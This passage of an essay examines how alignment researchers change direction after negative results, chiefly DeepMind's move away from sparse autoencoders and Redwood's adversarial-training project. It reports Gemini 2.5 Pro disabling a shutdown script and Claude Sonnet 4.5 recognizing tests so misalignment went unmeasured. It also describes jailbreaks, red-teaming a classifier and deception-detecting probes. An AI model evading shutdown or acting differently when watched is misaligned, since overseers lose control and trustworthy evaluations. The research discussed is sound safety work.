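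Some researchers gave up their views quickly. Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, set out to show his group that GPT-3 had only memorized its impressive answers. He gave it logic questions that he expected it to fail, tried several times and then told the group that he had been wrong. Potts had a professional stake in the older approach, but he had also committed himself, in front of his group, to a test that could prove him wrong.

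Others did not change their minds. Anna Rogers, at the IT University of Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine she was not worried, because she did not believe anybody had solved language. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the move towards chatbots a dead end. Bender had argued in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, so there is reason to doubt that wounded identity explains her criticism. Better performance does not refute her argument, because she had allowed that such a system might produce fluent text.

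Supporters of the new models could be just as attached to them. In late 2023, Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, reported that the latest GPT models were bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. She said some colleagues reacted almost as if she had hurt their baby. She also noticed that she was becoming the person who said what models could not do, and she did not want this to be all she did. People had come to see McCoy as an AI researcher, although he would have enjoyed studying grammar and human cognition more.

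Pressure from gatekeepers is harder to establish. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 researchers in the field between November 2022 and May 2023. One complained that everybody converges on a single approach and abandons everything else. Citation data partly support this, since 46.7% of the field's papers in 2021 cited BERT, a language model from 2018. Another participant said anybody who broke with the dominant approach would get bad reviews, which could now be fatal. But far more of those who criticized peer review blamed the field's rapid growth, which had left much of the reviewing to junior people under pressure to publish.

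Shared software may push researchers in the same direction even when nobody is defending a boundary. Participants told Gururaja and colleagues that free tools had made popular methods very easy to use, so a new student could start in weeks instead of six months. An unpopular method has no such tools, so anyone who wants to pursue it must build them.

These interviews provide little evidence about the people who lost most. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only researchers with at least three publications, and acknowledged that their sample represents people who succeeded and stayed. One participant mentioned peers from linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them, but the study did not include those peers. Quanta's interviewees included students and people who had moved on, among them Julian Michael, who became an alignment researcher, but they were looking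 back after several years and already knew how things had turned out.

Researchers can keep their subject even when their method becomes obsolete. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues compared the upheaval with one that began in 2005, when very large statistical models, built by counting short sequences of words, transformed machine translation. They argued that some problems outlast such changes and that researchers can still contribute meaningfully to them. Someone who identifies with one of those problems has less to give up when the methods change.

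### Labels in alignment research

Teams and jobs in alignment are often named after a method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both had interpretability teams, and companies advertise interpretability research jobs. MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, matches participants with mentors who usually have their own agendas. ARENA, which teaches technical skills, covers interpretability in a separate part of its course. A newcomer may therefore have a mentor, a project and a job title in interpretability before she has tried anything else.

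Going by the film actors, the label should help her at first. An employer can see where she fits, whereas a junior researcher with one project each in interpretability, adversarial training and policy might look as if she had failed to stick with anything. It becomes more of a burden if her method disappoints, or once she is established enough not to need the label. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team have commented publicly on their own label. Some other titles leave more room. When Quanta interviewed them, Michael was running a laboratory for "safety, evaluations and alignment" at the company Scale AI, and Sam Bowman, another former language researcher, was a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic.

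No published survey or interview study seems to have measured how attached alignment researchers are to their agendas, or whether the more attached ones respond differently to negative results. The claim that identity slows them down rests on analogy with other fields and on what a few people in the field have said about themselves and each other. For instance, some critics within alignment have complained that deference to a few admired figures kept interpretability dominant for too long, but others disagreed, and nobody has tested this complaint.

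Typecasting should be weaker in alignment research than in Hollywood because ability is easier to judge. Alignment researchers often publish their code and write openly about failed experiments, and an employer can ask an applicant to complete a short task. But leaders may matter more, because the field is so small that the same few people can be a junior researcher's mentors, referees and potential employers. A junior researcher who publishes a negative result about these people's method may worry about all three relationships at once.

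### When commitment is justified

Difficult research usually goes badly at first, so a field in which everybody left at the first negative result would finish very little. For example, some researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues recalled that funders in the early 2000s wanted measurable progress every year, and blamed this culture for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. The people who kept working on neural networks had years of unimpressive results, and many colleagues would have called them stubborn. Their methods then displaced those of researchers who had followed the evidence of the time. However, oral histories tend to leave out researchers who were equally stubborn about ideas that never worked.

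An expert who resists a negative result may also know something that her critics don't. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. If the autoencoder lost to the probe on a task with plenty of labels, she can fairly reply that she wants the autoencoder for problems nobody has thought to label. She may also recognize from experience that the autoencoder was badly trained. Outsiders are less likely to notice either point.

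A simple calculation shows how far an expert and an outsider can reasonably disagree. By Bayes' rule,

new odds that the method works = old odds × *P*(result if it works) / *P*(result if it doesn't).

Suppose she begins 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that autoencoders can do the job, and a failure like this one is three times as likely if they can't. The failure lowers her odds to 4 to 3, so she is now about 57% confident. An outsider who began at 50% would fall to 25%. Neither has misread the experiment, but she has reason to continue and he has reason to stop.

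Two more independent failures of the same kind should lower her estimate to about 13% and his to about 4%, so they nearly agree. If she is still at 80%, she must have treated each failure as equally likely whether or not the method works, usually by finding a separate excuse for it. Any one of those excuses could be correct, but it can be tested. The badly trained autoencoder, for example, can be trained again, and if it still performs worse than the probe, bad training doesn't explain the failure.

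## Two alignment teams that changed direction after disappointing results

In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders, a method it had spent much of the previous year on, had lost to linear probes, as the imagined researcher's autoencoder did. By December the team had given up the larger goal behind the method. Redwood Research, a small non-profit, had left adversarial training a few years earlier after missing its own target. Most of what outsiders know about the two cases comes from the people involved and their critics. The cases illustrate how a switch can go, but two are too few to establish its usual cost.

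### What the autoencoders were for

While a language model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in such a list seldom has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder converts the list **x** into a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild **x** from **z**. In the version DeepMind used, training looks for a small value of

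(error in rebuilding **x**) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **z**),

where λ sets how heavily each extra entry counts. The hope was that each entry of **z**, known as a feature, would correspond to one concept the model uses. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its statement of December 2025, the team recalled seeing this as a possible route to an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made much of its other work easier.

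Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers could not check the features against one. They instead tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of features. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was doing this work. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had a metric it could improve but did not know whether improving it helped.

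### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and other team members tested autoencoders on a task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised in unfamiliar ways. A linear probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe that used only a few meaningful features to ignore such patterns and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

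They combined harmful and harmless requests from public collections and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. A jailbreak is text intended to trick a model into complying, for example by asking it to play a character. They also paired some harmful passages with harmless requests, such as counting the words in the passage. The training data had 4,046 examples and used four jailbreaks and two of these harmless requests. The final test had 3,850 examples from different collections and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless requests, one of which asked for synonyms.

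The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

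The team then tested whether the autoencoders had missed concepts specific to chat because they had learned from ordinary text and not from conversations. They trained new autoencoders on conversations and also trained the existing ones further. Both approaches helped, but the further training closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the activations the autoencoders rebuilt instead of the originals. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered the score by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the further-trained autoencoders. The autoencoders were evidently discarding some useful information.

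The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for separating the two sets of requests seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others like it before making the comparison. That helped the linear probes too, so the final scores understate what the autoencoders contributed.

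Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders had performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. The team also became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should perform better. Some readers replied that autoencoders are mainly for finding things nobody has thought to label, which is a narrower claim than the method's supporters had been making.

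### A wider comparison

A single task might have been a bad choice, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., ICML 2025) used 113 datasets. One required a probe to recognize front-page headlines, and another required it to judge whether one statement followed from a second.

They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods on a set of practice examples and uses the best one on new examples. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether results on the new examples improved. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower performance because a method may do best on the practice examples by luck.

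The researchers then tested four conditions in which they expected autoencoders to have an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelled up to half of the examples, or tested the probes on prompts in a different form or language. For the last two conditions, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with a standard one, because misleading practice examples would have made the practitioner's choice arbitrary. Autoencoders gave no overall advantage in any of the conditions.

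Some early results had looked better. Most of the probes used only the activations at the end of a prompt. When the researchers let autoencoder probes combine information from the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Once the standard probes could do the same, the share fell to 8.7%. The two lead researchers wrote that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a strong rival method. This discouraged them because they had really wanted autoencoders to win.

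Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. But Smith and colleagues also cited work by Apollo Research, a separate organization, in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Others had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found autoencoders slightly better at detecting the misuse of biology. The unfavourable results are more credible because they came partly from people who had invested heavily in the method and might have defended it out of escalation of commitment.

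The DeepMind researchers said their own test alone would not have made them change direction. They were also influenced by the other negative results and by how few clear successes there were after so much work. They did less research on improving autoencoders but kept using them as a tool, and they did not advise everyone else to stop working on them. They thought the field had put too much effort into autoencoders because it had expected them to transform interpretability.

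### From a disappointing method to a different goal

Google DeepMind's interpretability team at first only gave one method a lower priority. By December 2025, it had also given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind now wanted the team to start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, find a similar task on today's models, and try the simplest methods first, developing complicated ones only if those failed.

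Work at Anthropic had impressed the DeepMind team. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and calculated the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting this difference while the model ran raised the measured rate to about 8%. The subtraction might itself have caused some of the misaligned behaviour, but the DeepMind team considered this unlikely. Autoencoders did no better than this method, although the team would have expected them to make this kind of intervention easier.

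Another project studied a model's behavior without examining its internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could look like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

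The team said that much of its expertise had carried over to such projects. It knew how to manipulate a model's internals, form and test hypotheses about confusing behaviour, and study one case closely until it had a reliable explanation. These skills are general, so they could plausibly transfer. But the evidence is the team's own judgement, and it acknowledged that a scientific mindset is hardly unique to interpretability. Nobody compared the team's performance on the new problems with that of equally able researchers who had never studied interpretability.

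The team also considered whether it was still doing mechanistic interpretability. It said its work was broader than that, and included research that uses a model's internals without explaining them, as in the Anthropic example, and research that explains behaviour without looking inside the model, as with Gemini. But it thought the right question was where people with these skills could do the most good. It said it did not particularly care what the work was called, which is easier for an established team to say than for a junior researcher.

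The team said it had made the change "over the past year". It had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, so nearly two years passed between starting that work and announcing a new programme. The team spent only part of this time learning a new kind of research. It spent much of it finding out whether the old kind was working, and thought it could have found out far sooner by testing autoencoders on practical tasks from the beginning.

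### Replies to DeepMind

One commenter on the statement said that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. He worried that asking researchers to plan for impact, and to expect results within about ten years, would steer them away from the curiosity behind important discoveries. David Bau, who had given the team feedback on a draft, published a response called *In Defense of Curiosity*.

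The Google DeepMind team had already accepted in its statement that undirected research might produce the most important insights, although its members disagreed about this. The team said that some of the field should work that way, but argued that too many researchers already did because they enjoy it. The team itself explored a new idea for about two weeks and then looked for an objective test of it.

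The team's favourite example partly supports the objection. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful during the research. One project he supervised went on for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced something testable. But Lindsey's group can study new models before almost anyone else, which makes interesting discoveries more likely. Newton, Darwin and Schrödinger are also exceptions that people remember.

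Other critics said they had been right all along. One, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities, wrote that he had left interpretability off the list because he doubted it would work, and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The team thanked several people, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, for making its arguments before it did. Another commenter had announced a similar move almost a year earlier.

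These critics deserve credit for a correct forecast, at least as of 2025. But anyone who expects ambitious methods to fail will usually be right, so the critics' record would be more impressive if they had also identified the methods that succeeded. A correct forecast also does not show that trying autoencoders was a mistake. The team's regret was narrower, in that it thought it had measured progress badly and so had taken too long to learn what the method could do.

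Another reply is that ambitious interpretability is still producing results. The team itself says that autoencoders and closely related tools have helped researchers discover that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. It also credits the tools with helping to uncover a goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team attributed these successes to useful but very incomplete understanding. Supporters of the ambitious approach could answer that an unfinished programme will produce incomplete understanding first. One defence of the approach, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, appeared a few days after the team's statement.

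The disagreement is mainly about whether more work will overcome the remaining obstacles. The team listed several, including persistent reconstruction errors and models' tendency to compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, but said it could not rule out that more time and investment would achieve the ambitious goals. It argued that one more researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, not that the approach was useless or that everyone should abandon it. It also admitted that it was hard to tell how many people were still pursuing the ambitious goals.

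### Redwood's attempt to eliminate failures

Redwood Research, based in Berkeley, California, had ten staff in October 2021. In its first large project, Redwood tried to make a language model that would never fail in one specified way. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Redwood's board, had proposed the project. It was practice for situations in which a single failure by a powerful AI system could be catastrophic.

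*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that was given three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. One language model wrote possible continuations. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each was to contain an injury and rejected any that scored above a threshold.

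The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly harmless, and then looked for passages describing injuries that it missed. Contractors wrote some of these passages by hand, and a language model paraphrased them to produce thousands more. In a final round, the contractors used software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the passages that had fooled the classifier to the training data and trained a new one.

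| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but a contractor using the software could still fool it in under half an hour. The remaining failures tended to be subtler. The original classifier had passed a story in which one character points out that another has only one hand left. In a small sample of the final classifier's failures, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the system themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

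Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The original classifier already missed only two injuries, mainly because the team could set a very strict threshold without making the stories noticeably worse. Even with a test of 100,033 labelled passages, the team could not tell which classifier was most reliable. This is a serious obstacle for research that aims at almost perfect reliability, because failures become too rare for researchers to measure improvements.

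NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper, so the project succeeded by academic standards, but it failed by Redwood Research's own. Redwood explained in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022) that it had originally wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as the team could tell. The result fell well short of that goal, and the team still found failures when it sampled stories at random.

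Redwood kept working on the problem at first. Its researchers thought they could learn faster from simpler examples, and tried several over the following months. When these also produced less progress than they wanted, they stopped. Interpretability became a major focus of Redwood's published research, and the organization temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it. By spring 2023, outside observers understood that Redwood was moving away from interpretability as well. Its reasons for the second move are less clear than those for the first.

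Its later work has been more practical. Shlegeris, one of its leaders, has written that he spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could take to reduce risk.

### What Redwood could have learned from the literature

In 2023, outside critics called the failure of Redwood's injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or perhaps thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make models resist deliberate attacks, with little success. Even when attackers could change a picture only slightly, the best image classifiers gave the right answer less than half the time on a standard test. Redwood had allowed its attackers to write anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics noted that few of Redwood's staff had much experience in machine learning, and thought it could have saved considerable time and money by reading more and consulting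 specialists.

An academic who had advised Redwood on the simpler experiments disagreed. He argued that people can always make an ambitious project's failure look obvious afterwards, and said colleagues had advised him against some of his own most successful projects because they seemed sure to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but handled it badly. It had pursued two ambitious goals at once, dealing with an unrestricted attacker and with a fuzzy human concept such as injury, when it mainly cared about the first. It had then taken several months to recognize that the simpler experiments were not working, when he thought it should have taken one or two.

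The adviser agreed that unfamiliarity with earlier research had slowed the team. It was once stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a version of a standard problem. He thought Redwood later took related research more seriously and would work much faster on a second attempt.

The critics replied that they did not object to the choice of problem either, but they still thought that a team entering such a well-studied area needed a new idea, and that it might have found one by reading more or consulting experts. They accepted that too much reading could lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily. The remaining disagreement is about how much Redwood could have learned from the literature. If earlier failures with images were a good guide to text, it could have learned most of the lesson before starting. Otherwise, better preparation would have saved weeks or months, but the team would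 still have had to run the experiments.

Some of Redwood's difficulty was therefore normal for a team entering a new area. It is hard to say how much of the disappointing result was due to adversarial training itself and how much to the team's inexperience with it. Inexperience is a less likely explanation for DeepMind's result, because its researchers had already worked on autoencoders for a long time and trained many of them.

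### Comparing the two moves

DeepMind's team changed direction less than Redwood did. It changed its goal and relied less on one method, while keeping its employer, its access to Google's models and most of its general skills. Redwood changed both its question and its methods when it went from adversarial training to interpretability, and changed its question again when it turned to measures for AI companies. But it stayed in alignment research, so none of these changes was as large as a move from physics to biology.

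Redwood changed direction faster than DeepMind's team. It published the paper in May 2022, reviewed the project four months later, and was leaving its next agenda, interpretability, by the following spring. It may have recognized failure quickly, or it may have given interpretability too little time. DeepMind's team had better evidence about what to work on next, because the experiments that showed the weakness of autoencoders also showed how well linear probes worked. Redwood learned that its system still failed, but not which other approach would succeed.

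The decisions also affected people differently. DeepMind's team said that it had chosen its new direction itself and had not needed to prove its usefulness to Google, though outsiders cannot easily check this. At Redwood, the leaders set the direction with help from advisers. According to the outside critics, several people lost their jobs after each change. The critics praised Redwood for being willing to change, and contrasted it with academic laboratories that stay with a mediocre agenda for years. They thought Redwood could have kept this flexibility with less disruption if it had tested its plans on a smaller scale and consulted more widely before hiring.

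Neither team has published a comparison of its output before and after the move, and nobody can observe what either would have produced if it had stayed on its original topic. In another year, DeepMind's researchers might have fixed the main flaws of autoencoders, or only made small improvements to an unimportant metric. Redwood might have found a better defence or failed again to find one. Other groups' progress on the same methods is only a rough guide, since those groups have different people and resources.

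Both teams were also unusual in explaining publicly what had gone wrong. The sceptic who had left interpretability off his list remarked, when he thanked Nanda, that "Most people pivot quietly." Teams that changed direction and regretted it have less reason to write about it, and so do teams that ignored a negative result and turned out to be right.

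## Moving alignment researchers after a negative result

Nobody has followed a large group of alignment researchers through a change of research agenda. Advice for an interpretability researcher whose autoencoder performed worse than a linear probe therefore has to draw on studies of biologists, physicists and inventors, and some of the findings fit her situation much better than others.

### How far the general evidence applies

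The pivot penalty is measured in citations, but her goal is to make AI systems safer. Citations may be a worse measure of success in alignment than in most fields. Much of the work appears in blog posts, workshop papers and company reports, where citations are a poor guide to how much it is used. Work meant to improve safety can also do harm. *What just happened?*, an essay whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, describes WebGPT, a project there that let a language model browse the web. Several alignment researchers worked on it, and one argument for it was roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. According to the essay, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. The author does not claim to be confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but if it has, WebGPT did harm regardless of how many people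 cited or used it.

The general studies may overstate her loss because alignment is a young field and, by Jones's reasoning, a newcomer has less to learn. Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so most of its veterans are only a few years ahead of a newcomer. Adversarial training has a longer history, and Redwood's critics thought the organization's work had suffered because it didn't know that history.

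Her move might not count as a large pivot, because papers on interpretability and adversarial training appear at the same conferences. In one project, a language model sorted the papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It put 657 in interpretability and 298 in adversarial robustness, which includes adversarial training. If a database treated each conference as one journal, her first paper on the new topic could have a pivot size close to 0, and one would expect little loss of impact.

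A low score would not make the move easy, because she would still need new code and would have to learn how a new kind of experiment goes wrong. Alnor's results suggest that experience with a topic matters more than specialization, and she would have almost no experience with the new topic, whatever her reference list looked like.

Her reputation may survive the move better than a biologist's would. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in late 2025. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and found both far more informative than publications. The report suggested that mentors assess research judgement, speed, communication and independence, none of which is specific to one research agenda. The field is also small enough that the head of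 an adversarial training group may already know her supervisor.

Switching topics is more worrying in alignment than in other fields mainly because alignment researchers may have less time. Many of them think the most useful work has to happen before very capable AI systems arrive, possibly within a few years. If they are right, a year of learning a new topic takes up a large part of the time a researcher has left to do that work, whereas a biologist who loses a year early in her career has decades to make it up.

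### How long a move takes to pay off

A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. Suppose her present work is worth *v*₀ a year and the new work would be worth *v*₁ once she has learned it. During the ramp-up time *T*, she produces on average a fraction *f* of *v*₁. Over a horizon of *H* years, longer than *T*, staying is worth *v*₀ × *H*. Moving is worth *f* × *v*₁ × *T* during the ramp-up and *v*₁ × (*H* − *T*) afterwards. If *v*₁ is greater than *v*₀, the move pays when

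*H* > *v*₁ × *T* × (1 − *f*) / (*v*₁ − *v*₀).

The values below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for alignment researchers.

| Assumptions | The move pays if the horizon exceeds |
|---|---|
| *v*₀ = 0.6, *v*₁ = 1, *T* = 1 year, *f* = 0.3 | 1.75 years |
| As in the first row, with a lasting 20% loss in the new area (*v*₁ = 0.8) | 2.8 years |
| As in the first row, with faster learning (*f* = 0.5) | 1.25 years |
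| As in the first row, with more valuable old work (*v*₀ = 0.8) | 3.5 years |
| As in the first row, with much less valuable old work (*v*₀ = 0.2) | The move pays at once |

The move is worthwhile immediately whenever *f* × *v*₁ exceeds *v*₀, because she then does more good as a beginner in the new area than as an expert in the old one. An *f* of 0.3 is cautious, because someone who improved steadily from no output to full output would average 0.5. But the rule leaves out the time of the people who help her. If they give up a tenth of a working year worth *v*₁, the 1.75 years becomes 2.

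The answer depends heavily on *v*₀, which is also what a negative result leaves most uncertain. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, one failure left an expert 57% confident in autoencoders and an outsider 25% confident. Suppose the old agenda is worth as much as the new one if the method works, and nothing if it doesn't. By the expert's estimate, *v*₀ is 0.57 and the move takes about 1.6 years to become worthwhile. By the outsider's estimate, *v*₀ is 0.25 and the researcher should move now. The two could therefore give her opposite advice even if they agreed on everything about the new topic.

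Her own estimates may not be reliable either. *What just happened?* points out that the future could go so many ways that people can easily find a scenario in which their favourite line of research matters. The essay is about researchers who justified work that made AI more capable, but she could overrate an agenda in the same way, whether it's one she has spent years on or a fashionable one she would like to join. She could ask people with no stake in either agenda to estimate both values before she tells them her own.

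The horizon is how long the new work will stay useful, which may be shorter than the time until very capable AI arrives, because the new agenda can also fail. Redwood changed direction often enough that a move that needed 1.75 years to become worthwhile might never have done so.

She can run another test before deciding whether to move. Suppose three more months on autoencoders would settle whether they work, and that she would otherwise move now, given the values in the first row. By waiting, she would lose an expected 0.1 of a year's work, which is a quarter of a year times the gap between 1 and 0.6. If she moved and the old agenda was as good as the new one, she would lose 0.7 of a year to ramp-up unnecessarily. The test is therefore worth running if the chance that it will show the old agenda is as good exceeds 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Few tests are that conclusive, and an inconclusive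 one still takes three months.

### Moves that reuse skills

The easiest way to redirect a researcher is to find a better problem close to her current work. Nanda has described his team filtering possible projects first for those that matter most to making advanced AI go well, then for those where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage.

Google DeepMind explained where that advantage lies in a companion to its December 2025 statement. When a model does something harmful, such as adding a security flaw to important code, someone has to determine whether it was scheming or merely confused. Interpretability researchers are used to investigating such cases, and they can also compare a model before and after safety training to see what the training changed. Linear probes make good monitors where compute is limited, because they reuse calculations the model already performs.

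The team also named areas where its skills would help less. It saw a limited role for itself in AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a model that may be misaligned without letting it do serious damage. That role was mainly to build monitors that need little compute and to investigate suspicious behaviour. The team was hopeful about using a model's internals to influence training, but warned that such methods have to compete with the simple alternative of collecting better data. These are the team's own judgements about its strengths, though it had some reason to be modest after the autoencoder results.

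For the imagined researcher, building linear probes that detect deception would be a short move, because she already knows how to extract and analyse activations. Suppose the work is worth 0.8 a year, less than adversarial training at 1, but takes only three months to learn, during which she produces 70% of her full output. If she makes this move, the total value of her work overtakes what she would have produced by staying at 0.6 in under four months. Compared with moving to adversarial training on the terms in the first row of the table, it is better for any horizon shorter than 3.2 years.

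It could also be a step towards the longer move. Once she has a working probe, she would naturally ask next whether someone can write a prompt that fools it, and answering that would teach her some of what adversarial training requires. The physicists in *Become a better you* seem to have made most of their large changes of direction through small steps like these.

Some moves that look short require skills a researcher may not have. The people MATS Research interviewed distinguished research at the leading AI companies from the work of putting safety measures into products. Engineers who do the product work have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or at following instructions. This takes senior software skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the companies tend to fill these jobs from their own engineering staff. An interpretability researcher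 who can invent a good monitor may therefore still be a poor choice to install it.

### Help from insiders and specialists

Moving to a more distant topic is easier with help from someone who knows it, but alignment has few such people to spare. According to MATS Research, organizations with money to hire often cannot, because each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of supervision falls. These organizations therefore choose people who need little supervision.

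An experienced researcher who changes topics may need less of a specialist's time than a new graduate would, perhaps an hour a week instead of a day, because she can already design experiments and write up results. But she would still compete with beginners for the same few specialists. If ten interpretability researchers joined an area with three senior specialists, they would probably end up teaching each other.

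Hill and colleagues suggested another approach, in which organizations enter a new area by hiring people who already work in it. A specialist in adversarial training would bring the experience that the interpretability researcher lacks, and she could keep doing what she does best. Redwood might have avoided some of its early difficulties this way.

Hiring a specialist helps the organization more reliably than it helps the field. If she was already doing equally useful work at another alignment group, the field gains nothing. The gain is larger when she comes from academic machine learning or a company where she was making models more capable. She would then have to learn why alignment researchers care about certain failures, which takes time, though perhaps not much.

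Recruitment can also be slow. One experienced professional trying to enter AI safety described an eight-stage hiring process that took eight months, for a role managing a small team. This is a single case, and the job was not in research, but a group that needs eight months to hire an outsider could have spent most of that time retraining one of its own researchers.

### Steering newcomers

In a fast-growing field, an agenda can lose much of its share of researchers without anybody leaving it. Suppose that 40 of a field's 100 researchers work on one agenda, the field grows by 25% a year, and every newcomer chooses something else. After two years there are about 156 researchers, and the 40 make up 26% of them. Reaching 26% immediately by redirecting people would mean moving 14 of the 40. If each lost 0.7 of a year's work, they would lose almost ten years in total. Newcomers also need time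 to get up to speed, but they would have needed it on the old agenda too.

The assumed growth rate is realistic. A September 2025 count found about 620 full-time-equivalent staff at organizations doing technical AI safety research. A curve fitted to the figures since 2010 rose by 21% a year, while growth from an estimated 300 people in 2022 implies about 27%. The true headcount is probably higher. Commenters pointed out that the count missed many academics and Chinese groups, and a member of one university centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the ten listed.

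The assumed 40% is higher than interpretability's actual share. Organizations classified under interpretability had about a fifth of the 620. That figure is rough because the count gave each organization a single category, so it included everyone listed at Anthropic and left out the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

Expecting every newcomer to avoid an agenda is unrealistic. If a fifth of them joined it, its share of the field after two years would be 33%, and if they joined in the same proportion as existing researchers, it would stay at 40%. Growth also reduces only the agenda's share, and the same 40 people would still be working on it. If their work was worthless before, the field would keep losing all their time.

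Conference paper counts suggest that growth can quickly change which topics dominate a field. Adversarial robustness was the largest area of AI safety at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The number of safety papers roughly doubled that year, from 48 to 101, so newcomers could account for the change. The published counts do not show how many researchers moved between the two areas.

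Training programmes are the most obvious way to steer people. One estimate had 2,000 to 2,500 people completing AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of staff counted in 2025. A programme can influence fellows' topics through its choice of mentors, but those mentors come from the existing field. If many senior researchers work on the disappointing agenda, many fellows will too. A few senior researchers may have to change topics before newcomers can.

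Programmes and funders also reach a shrinking share of the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences had a detectable connection to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The method misses some connections, but most of the growth is evidently coming from researchers whom no alignment programme selected. They will choose topics partly based on what their universities reward and what they see at conferences, so publishing negative results prominently may influence more of them than any fellowship could.

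### Junior or senior, some or all

Junior researchers seem the obvious choice to move. They have less knowledge tied to the old method and more years ahead, and the measured harm to doctoral students from changing subject was only modest. Moving may still set them back, since the pivot penalty also appeared in the first years of a career.

The shortage of supervisors is a reason to move some senior researchers. A senior researcher who changes agenda loses more specialized knowledge than a junior one, but once she has learned the new area she can supervise others in it. Most of the technical organizations MATS Research spoke to expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experiments. The interviewees also said that senior engineers benefited much more from AI tools because they could recognize badly designed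 code. If the same is true of research, AI tools would shorten the time it takes to learn a new area more for senior researchers than for junior ones. These are impressions and forecasts, and nobody had formally checked the accuracy of the programme's similar report from 2024.

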